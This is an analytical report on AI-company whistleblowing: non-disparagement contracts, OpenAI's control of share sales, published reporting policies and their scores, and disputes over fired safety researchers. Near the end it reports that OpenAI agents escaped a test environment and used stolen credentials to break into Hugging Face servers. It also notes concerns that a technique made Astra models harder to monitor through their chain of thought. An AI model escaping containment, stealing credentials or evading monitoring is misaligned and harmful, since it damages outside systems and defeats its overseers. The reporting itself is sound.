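It was also unclear at first how many people had heard from the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. It expressed particular concern about former employees who now evaluated or regulated AI, including senior staff at the British and American government AI safety institutes. It asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. One commenter replied that officials in such posts usually have reason to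 avoid criticising particular companies anyway. Another answered that if they ever had to speak, an undisclosed personal reason to stay silent would be a serious matter.

The count of five was a poor guide, partly for the reason Schlatter gave. Piper, who had better information, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. OpenAI did not reliably contact people who had signed earlier, but it released them if they asked.

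The exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, covers few people, but some are important. Piper named Sutskever, who could explain Altman's dismissal better than almost anyone, and thought it probably also covered Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI. OpenAI's retreat therefore fell short of the first principle, under which a company would not enforce any non-disparagement agreement, mutual or not, against risk-related criticism.

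### The power over share sales

A former employee with vested units in a private company cannot sell them on a stock exchange, so she has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which approved buyers purchase units from staff. OpenAI set the timing and price of these sales and decided who could take part.

Vox reported that when one departing employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity. Instead, it sent new papers threatening to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing from him. This is probably why the signatories wrote "hindering" a vested benefit and not just "cancelling" it.

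Even former employees who had signed everything had less access to share sales than current employees. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), in at least two tender offers former employees could sell at most $2 million, while current employees could sell $10 million. Former employees also usually sold months later than current ones. A spokesperson told CNBC that everyone eligible had been offered the same price, whatever they had signed, but this did not address how much they could sell.

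Suppose a researcher left with units worth $10 million and their price did not change. A colleague who stayed could sell an identical holding in a single tender offer, but the researcher would need five. OpenAI hoped to hold about one a year, so she would sell her last units about four years after her first. After the first sale, $8 million would still depend on the company's willingness to let her into later offers. Even without a non-disparagement clause, she would have a financial reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI during those four years.

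OpenAI could also have ended her stake altogether. The exit letter made her a "withdrawn member" on the day she left, and the holding company's rules allowed OpenAI to redeem such a member's units at any time for their fair market value. Some employees feared that this value might be zero, because they had reported a value of $0 to the tax authorities when they received their units. That fear was probably exaggerated, since a claim on future profits can be worth nothing when granted and a great deal later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

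Redemption at a fair price could still be expensive for her. OpenAI's valuation rose from a little over $80 billion in mid-2024 to $852 billion in August 2026. Each unit gained less than the company as a whole because the company issued new shares in between. But even a fivefold rise would have turned her remaining $8 million into $40 million, so a forced sale in 2024 would have cost her $32 million.

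Lawyers were less shocked by these terms than by the threat to cancel equity. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so. Two other lawyers, who did not want to be named, saw legal trouble in OpenAI keeping people who had joined competitors out of its official tender offers.

Most of these rules lasted only a few weeks after the letter. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described the changes, which OpenAI gave to its staff in an internal document that June:

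| | Earlier rules | Rules from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on sales | $2 million for former and $10 million for current employees, in at least two sales | The same limit for both |
| Former employees at competitors | Outside the official tender offers | Included with other former employees |
| Forced redemption at fair market value | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise its documents |
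| More sellers than buyers want | Former employees usually sold separately, months later | Current employees sell first |

OpenAI applied the new rules that December, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Fortune (2024) reported that each participant could sell up to $10 million, with preference for current employees if too many people wanted to sell. The researcher in the example could now sell all her stock at once, provided the total offered didn't exceed SoftBank's limit. If current employees had offered $1.5 billion of stock and former employees $300 million, former employees could have sold only $100 million. If that amount were divided in proportion to what each of them offered, she could have sold about $3.3 million of her $10 million.

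This remaining disadvantage applies to anyone who leaves, whether or not they criticise the company, and it threatens free speech much less than the old rules did. It mainly keeps a critic waiting for the next sale. OpenAI has promised to treat her equally in that sale, but it could revise that policy.

OpenAI has continued to include former employees in share sales. In August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. It has also opened its charitable donation scheme to former employees, as Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* noted. The change mattered to people like Barnes, who had pledged 80% of her OpenAI equity to charity in 2021 but found that the company would not let her donate it directly.

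Former employees still depend on OpenAI's permission to sell their equity. A month before the buyback, a former researcher named Ho, who was not in a dispute with OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his locked-up equity, a "huge proportion" of his net worth. If the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, former employees will eventually be able to sell without its permission, and it will lose most of this leverage.

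### Other companies

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms. He added that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. In October 2024 the company added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing severe risks, that no non-disparagement clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Of the companies considered here, Anthropic has come closest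 to adopting the first principle in writing.

Google declined to comment on the letter when it appeared. There is little evidence that Google DeepMind used agreements like OpenAI's. One commenter on the forum post about OpenAI wrote that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement, and that his only similar obligation to Alphabet, Google's parent company, was a "way more normal" time-limited non-solicitation clause. One person's contract doesn't show what the company requires of others.

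Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir about her time there. Meta invoked the severance agreement she had signed in 2017, and an arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book. Her dispute was not about the risks of AI, but it is relevant to Barnes's view that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be entirely against OpenAI's interests. Meta's attempt to silence Wynn-Williams brought her book a great deal of publicity, as Barnes's reasoning would suggest, but the risk of that did not deter Meta.

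Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are not known to have made a public promise like Anthropic's. Their employees have to rely on the terms of their own contracts, so anyone considering a job at one of them would be wise to ask for the exit paperwork before signing an employment contract.

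## The second principle: an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body

The second principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would give current and former employees a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They could use it to report confidential information, which they can't reveal in public even if they are free to criticise the company there.

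### The design

The signatories did not explain "verifiably". The natural reading is that an employee should be able to check that nobody can identify her, rather than take the company's word for it. An outside auditor could test whether a system records her name, but not whether a company will keep a promise not to look for it.

Recipients need some assurance that an anonymous message comes from an insider. An internal document that few people could have obtained provides that assurance, but it also makes the sender easier to identify.

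Saunders explained in his commentary why the channel has three recipients. He said it is for employees who don't trust their company's leaders, since those who do can use normal channels. He argued that leaders are tempted to play down problems that could hurt the company's reputation, so someone without that conflict of interest should see the report at the same time.

In his example of a good channel, a report goes at the same time to every board member, to an employee of a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technically trained employee of a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. In his bad example, the company runs a whistleblower phone line to a single board member, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

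A report is more likely to get a hearing if it goes to all three recipients at once. As a rough illustration, suppose each recipient has an even chance of taking a justified report seriously. A report to one of them then gets a hearing half the time, while a report to all three gets a hearing from at least one of them seven times in eight. If the report instead has to pass from one to the next, and any of them can stop it, it gets through all three only one time in eight. Real recipients influence each other, so the true figures would be less extreme. But a board member who knows that a regulator has the same report has less reason to suppress it.

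The drawback is that confidential information leaves the company with every report, even when a colleague could have resolved the concern quickly. Saunders accepted that companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. He wanted the independent organisation to have a duty to protect the information it receives, and he considered it misuse for an employee to submit intellectual property unrelated to any concern in the hope that it would leak. He thought the organisation should ideally be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue.

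### One report and four ways to fail

Suppose a researcher discovers that her company tested a model for dangerous abilities, then changed it substantially and is about to release it without testing it again. Her manager approved the release, so she reports the problem through the company's anonymous website. She describes the change, attaches a test log and receives a password that lets her return to read messages.

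An employee might anonymously report a problem and cite a log that only six people could access. If she then tells an investigator that she first noticed the problem at a meeting, and only three of the six attended it, her manager has a one in three chance of guessing her name, even though the website kept it secret. She could leave out the log and the meeting, but the company might then dismiss the report as too vague to investigate. Better software can't solve this problem, which is worst in small specialist teams.

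Next, the investigator has to find out whether the change to the model matters, and asks the people who understand the model best. Those people also decided to release it, so the company is in effect asking them to review their own decision. They reply that the right people considered the question and made a reasonable choice, which may be correct.

A financial or consumer regulator that also receives the report will know how to investigate a misleading statement but may not know whether additional training invalidates a safety test. A technical agency could tell the regulator, but it couldn't order the company to do anything. Saunders's description of a good channel includes both for this reason.

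Finally, she may hear nothing, and then she can't tell whether the company fixed the problem, rejected her concern or never read it. Saunders imagined a company that gives itself 30 days to say how it will address a concern. That is reasonable for most problems, but if the release is ten days away, her answer could come 20 days after the release.

### OpenAI's answer on the day

When Roose asked about the letter, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She added that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. According to AIWI, she also mentioned the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had created about a week earlier. Google declined to comment.

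The hotline was also new. OpenAI (2026) dates this "Integrity Line" to April 2024, the month Kokotajlo left, in a statement accompanying its current policy. Ziegler was not reassured and told CNN, as Hilton also argued, that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

OpenAI (2024) published the hotline's rules four months after the letter, in its three-page Raising Concerns Policy. The company said it had long had such a policy, so the text is probably a fair guide to how the hotline worked in June. The hotline met part of the second principle. Staff could report anonymously at any hour, and OpenAI prohibited its personnel from trying to identify them.

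OpenAI's policy lacked the rest of what the letter proposed. It covered officers, employees and "extended workers" such as contractors, but not former employees. Reports went to OpenAI's own staff, who passed certain categories on to the board's audit committee. Employees could contact government agencies, but they had to do so separately, and OpenAI named no independent body with expertise in AI. The policy didn't promise feedback, though people who gave their names might receive some "on a case-by-case basis".

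The most serious gap was in how OpenAI handled decisions that were legal but dangerous. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, including breaches of law or company policy on AI safety, but it referred complaints about research plans or product launches to "the appropriate teams who have responsibility" for them. If the researcher with the untested model had raised her concern, OpenAI would therefore have sent it to the people launching the model, unless she could show that they had broken a rule. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also criticised the role of OpenAI's lawyers, who helped run the reporting channels and would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

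### What companies have published since

For more than a year, OpenAI was the only frontier AI company with a published whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 AIWI started a campaign for the other companies to publish theirs. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), more than 30 organisations and experts supported it, including Transparency International, Russell and Lessig.

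Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that December, but it covered only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic keeps its general whistleblowing policy internal. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (AIWI, 2025) explains that employees can report anonymously through an outside provider, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, so the first look at an alleged breach goes to an executive with a stake in the scaling policy's success. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well the system works, which AIWI considered a first among frontier AI companies. In February 2026, it expanded the reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

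In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. The new policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so employees no longer have to allege that somebody broke a rule (OpenAI, 2026). They can report such concerns through the Integrity Line, which the Compliance team now manages. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify them and can send them questions without learning who they are. This is better than a ban on trying to identify them, though they still have to trust that OpenAI's description is accurate.

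However, OpenAI handles safety concerns less strictly than misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. In some cases, such as harassment or retaliation, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and may conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision. It may also pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to say when the review is over but sets no deadline, so an employee who reports a dangerous model may wait indefinitely for an update, unless the danger also involves an intentional breach of OpenAI's AI policies.

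OpenAI justifies the difference by arguing that evaluating a safety concern takes a lot of context and is best done in ordinary discussions during research and product development. That is probably true of most concerns. The argument is less persuasive for those that reach the hotline, since such discussions have usually already failed to resolve them.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full policies. The table therefore combines OpenAI's policy and AIWI's description of Anthropic's channel with companies' answers and the Future of Life Institute's findings in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and its successor, *AI Safety Index* (2026).

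| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Full policy | Policy on Responsible Scaling Policy breaches | Google's code of conduct | Summary in code of conduct | None |
| Who is covered | Employees, interns, contractors, others providing services | Employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Employees; no details on others |
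| Former employees | Only where EU law requires it | Yes | Yes, with fewer channels | Yes | Not stated |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside provider | Yes, with technical protection | Promised in planned AI risk procedure | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
| Outside recipients, if the employee contacts them herself | Government authorities | Regulators and AI safety bodies | Regulators and AI safety bodies | Government authorities | Government authorities |
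| Deadline for reply | Misconduct: 2 business days, update in 30 days; AI safety concerns: none | None found | Receipt in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | None found | None |
| Regular public statistics | None | None | None | None | None |

None of these companies is known to send reports to an outside recipient automatically. They let an employee approach a regulator herself, as the law often requires them to, but she then has to find the right official, prove that she is an insider and protect her identity. The signatories wanted the company to help with all of this.

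Meta's planned procedure for AI risks is the furthest from the letter's proposal. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee worried about a decision by Meta's AI leadership would be reporting it to that same leadership.

The other companies in the 2026 index offer less. The French company Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but has not published the policy. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer. The institute found no public policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

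### Two assessments of the policies

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, scored nine companies' policies on 29 items in five categories. It took most of the items from international standards for whistleblowing systems and from the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added several about AI. Each item is worth up to ten points, and the overall score is the average of the five categories:

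| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind received zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although the deadlines in the table come from its answer to the institute's 2025 survey. It reported no changes in 2026. The institute also gave zero wherever it found no information, so some of the lowest scores may reflect secrecy rather than missing safeguards.

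The survey answers also need checking against company policies. The institute asked whether companies protect employees who go to regulators, journalists or civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most generous option, "broadly protected", but added a note that mentions only government agencies. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, and its only protection for going to the media is in an appendix on EU law.

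Of the 45 scores the institute gave for oversight of the systems, 44 were zero. This category covers statistics on outcomes, rules for keeping and deleting reports, secure records, staff training and independent certification. The exception was Meta, which received full marks for training. No company therefore scored anything for an independent audit, which would be the most direct way to verify that a channel is anonymous. No company publishes regular figures on reports received, complaints of retaliation or users' satisfaction, although Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic has informally given the evaluator METR some information on how often employees use its channel.

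Good marks for a written policy are also weak evidence of how a company behaves. Meta ranked fourth while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, and the institute noted the contradiction.

AIWI examined OpenAI in more depth. Before the company revised its policy in 2026, AIWI compared the 2024 version with Transparency International's principles and the EU directive, and had lawyers and whistleblowing specialists review the analysis. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new policy addresses eight of them "significantly or partially", including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when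 the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

AIWI still found no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for employees who disagree with the outcome. It was also unclear how independent Compliance is of the company's lawyers and executives. Outside the EU, OpenAI did not promise to ask employees for consent before sharing information that could identify them. The policy also lacked some commitments that California law now requires, such as monthly updates on an investigation. Perhaps most importantly, OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding where no statute supports it, because American employment contracts usually let companies dismiss people at will.

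AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, but the Future of Life Institute ranked it third. Both can be right, because AIWI compared published texts, while the institute also gave credit for survey answers about policies that outsiders can't read. AIWI's approach is fairer to a company that publishes its rules and exposes them to criticism.

Neither organisation is neutral, because both want stronger protection for whistleblowers. Russell, who endorsed both the 2024 letter and AIWI's campaign, was also one of the seven experts who graded companies for the index. But readers can easily check much of their criticism of OpenAI against its policy, and AIWI credited the company for its improvements.

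There is much less evidence about what employees think. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* describes interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. These people may not be typical, since they had agreed to talk to a group that campaigns on the subject. AIWI has since designed a staff survey with Coventry University, but says it will not use the results to compare or rank companies. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey as a test, with at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its index lists no such survey for any of the nine companies.

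### Advice from outside

AIWI recommends that employees talk to an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern inside the company. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people for information about financial wrongdoing. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, compared with 95% of people in documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, both from financial regulation, but if the percentages described the same population, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. The real ratio could be quite different, though a higher risk makes sense because a company can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has complained.

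The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, goes further and generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the main law protecting SEC whistleblowers from retaliation does not cover people who report only to their employer, so for concerns within the SEC's remit, reporting to the SEC and the employer at the same time would help protect the employee.

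AIWI was founded in 2024 and is hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German charity. It offers insiders grants towards their defence and puts them in touch with lawyers who work for free. Employees who aren't sure whether a worry is justified can use its Third Opinion service to put questions anonymously to independent experts they help choose. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry.

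The researcher with the untested model could ask Third Opinion whether additional training can invalidate a safety test. She couldn't send the log, because the service is for questions that reveal no confidential information. An independent body like the one the signatories proposed could receive the log. The British and American government institutes that test frontier models are obvious candidates, since they have the expertise and OpenAI already gives them early access to its systems. But OpenAI's policy doesn't mention either as a place to take a concern.

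## The third principle: open criticism and contact with outsiders

In its third principle, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks companies to "support a culture of open criticism". Current and former employees could take risk-related concerns to the public, the board, regulators or an independent expert body, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. An employee could then describe the meeting that convinced her the company was reckless, whereas the first principle would only let her call it reckless. Employees could raise these concerns under their own names, and current employees could do so while still working at the company.

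### Trade secrets and other confidential information

Trade secrets are only one kind of confidential information. As an example, Saunders imagines a company that openly discusses internally how little it cares whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside would break an ordinary confidentiality agreement, even though she would give competitors no help, since she would reveal nothing about how the technology works. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers counted even the company's "philosophies" as confidential, and indifference to fairness is arguably one.

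The researcher with the untested model, discussed under the second principle, is in a similar position. She knows how her company changed the model, that it did not repeat the safety tests, and why her manager approved the release anyway. The method is a trade secret. The missing tests and the manager's reasons may embarrass the company, but no competitor could build anything with them, so the third principle would let her talk about both.

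The distinction is harder to apply when the danger comes from the design itself. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers check this "chain of thought" for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra models and the concern that it made them harder to monitor in this way. An employee could mention that the models are harder to monitor, which is a risk-related concern, without explaining the technique, which is a trade secret. A skilled competitor might still learn something from that. OpenAI has done roughly the same itself by acknowledging in its published material on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor, as Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

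The signatories did not say who should decide whether a trade secret is "appropriately protected". If the company decides, it can call almost anything a trade secret, but an employee who decides for herself may give away something valuable by mistake. Achiam, the OpenAI scientist who criticised the letter, would have avoided the problem by asking only for freedom to discuss risk "without confidential material", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Companies could have accepted that more easily, but it would have added little to the first principle, and the employee in Saunders's example would still have to keep quiet about fairness.

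The signatories wanted more than permission to speak. Saunders describes a company that encourages its staff to post once a month about how work on its safety systems is going, including what is going badly. In his bad version, managers quietly reprimand anyone who posts something negative. An outsider who reads only cheerful posts can't tell whether the work is going well or managers are suppressing complaints. Saunders considers it a misuse of the posts if an employee attacks her manager in a way that has nothing to do with the systems she works on. But he says a company would violate the principle if it fired someone for a research paper that criticised the AI industry using only public information.

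### Pressure outside the contract

In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Barnes wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies honestly "beyond small numbers of trusted people". The pressures she listed were confidentiality, companies' informal power and researchers' wish to seem neutral. A written commitment could do much more about confidentiality than about the other two.

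Confidentiality duties are the easiest to change because companies write them. They could add an exception for risk-related concerns that reveal no trade secrets, and an employee could show that exception to a lawyer before speaking.

A company could also promise not to retaliate against a critic's colleagues, but the colleagues would struggle to prove that it had broken the promise. A manager who cuts the computing power of the critic's old team can usually give another reason for it. Joint research is even harder to protect, because no company will agree to work with every critic forever. At most, a company could publish the terms on which outside safety researchers get access, and promise not to withdraw it because they published something unwelcome.

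A company can't change an outside organisation's wish to stay neutral. Organisations that test AI models depend on companies for access and have good reasons to be discreet. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. These rules probably help METR get access, but they also mean that an AI company employee who tells METR about a problem can't expect it to tell the public.

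Researchers can also come under pressure when they try to publish. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024, he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what was fit to publish. Brundage's complaint is somewhat more credible because he was not attacking the company, and even thanked Altman for comments on a draft. A company could address much of this by stating in writing who may block a paper and on what grounds.

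Achiam called employees' freedom to discuss risks in public an "unofficial-official policy", and feared the letter would damage the trust it relied on. His description may have been accurate in 2024, but an employee who relies on an unwritten permission has no rule to cite if her managers decide she has gone too far. In two of the three disputes below, the employees said they had followed the norms of the time, while OpenAI said they had mishandled information.

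### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The Information reported that the company had accused both of leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The Information also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

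Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz summarised. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against spies, especially Chinese ones, who might steal its models or research. After a serious security incident he sent the memo to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, the company asked about his views on security and his loyalty, and went through his communications.

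By his account, OpenAI's main charge concerned a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential parts. The company pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, but he did not consider the timeline secret because it matched the superalignment team's public mission. The company also said he had not been forthcoming, because he could not remember whom he had sent the document to, and it objected to his policy discussions with outsiders, including a think tank. He said such discussions were normal at OpenAI.

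OpenAI had not replied when Mowshowitz wrote, more than a week after the interview. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

The two accounts are closer than they look. Aschenbrenner said the company told him the security memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". If so, OpenAI did object to the document he shared, but would only have warned him for it without the memo. Firing him because of the memo would clearly violate the third principle, under which employees may take concerns to the board. OpenAI denies the connection, and nobody has published a record of the conversation. Outsiders also cannot compare the document he shared with the original to see whether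 he had removed enough. They can judge only the planning date, which would hardly have helped a competitor build a model.

### A dispute over a product launch, January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led the team that writes the rules for its products. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that she had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She had told colleagues that she was worried about harm to users, and that the company's safeguards were not good enough at blocking child-exploitation material or keeping teenagers away from adult content.

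OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the newspaper that the allegation was completely false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised while working there.

The order of events proves little, because executives often oppose product launches and keep their jobs, and companies receive genuine complaints about discrimination. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the complaint and the investigation, and know how OpenAI treated other managers facing similar complaints. None of this is available, because personnel files are normally private, for good reasons.

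A written promise to tolerate criticism would have helped her very little. OpenAI could sign the third principle and still say it had dismissed her for something unrelated. She would need someone independent with the power to read the file, such as a court or an outside investigator both sides had accepted.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni, autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident. The researchers' report revealed more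 about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved.

That autumn, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

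The Associated Press published *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) on 9 October, the day OpenAI publicly replied to the researchers. The dismissals had happened at least eight days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reveals the Hugging Face incident |
| Late August | METR releases its report |
| 1 September | The Information publishes its article on the Astra models |
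| 12 September | Altman supports "employee-like access" for independent evaluators |
| 29 September | OpenAI signs a White House accord that includes a commitment to outside auditing or evaluation |
| 1 October | The *Wall Street Journal* reports the dismissals |
| 7 October | OpenAI circulates an internal memo about them |
| 8 October | The three researchers post their letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI answers in a post on X |

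OpenAI may have fired the researchers a few days before 1 October, the date that Turner, Scorah and Koch give. The newspaper reported the dismissals on 1 October, two days after the accord, and the researchers wrote on 8 October only that OpenAI had fired them "last week".

The researchers addressed their four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of The Information's article and said the article had damaged their work on industry-wide limits. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Each gave a different account of the dismissal.

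Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason the company gave was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it didn't tell him which conversation it meant or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

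Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied ever doing. In the letter, the three wrote that he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

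Wang said that OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email, a matter unrelated to METR. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. She could not remove the access herself, and the executive's emails appeared mixed in with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

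### What OpenAI said, and what would settle it

OpenAI first said, on 1 October, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but did not say which policies the three had broken. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's 9 October statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI insisted that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

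OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem. That fits what Korbak and Balesni say the company told them.

OpenAI had invited METR in, and METR couldn't investigate a break-in without asking about internal systems, so Korbak must have shared some non-public information with the company's approval. The dispute can therefore only be about how much he shared, or how he shared it. Under the third principle, the important question would be whether he revealed trade secrets that METR did not need. OpenAI has not said whether it thinks he did.

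OpenAI and the researchers also disagree about whether the company's policies were clear. OpenAI said they were, while the researchers wrote that the investigation was "without precedent" and that the company was still developing its internal policies during the work. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about sensitive information but no settled rule about what an outside investigator could be told. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the policies that applied in August and September.

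METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment to NPR, and its confidentiality policy would make it difficult to comment. Wang's account should be the easiest to check because IT departments normally keep records of requests and of who opened which message, but only OpenAI has those records.

Turner, Scorah and Koch, each of whom has worked at a frontier AI company or helps whistleblowers, see the dismissals as proof that companies can't police themselves. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The timing is awkward for the company, but their argument assumes that OpenAI fired them for contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes and Wang's case does not support.

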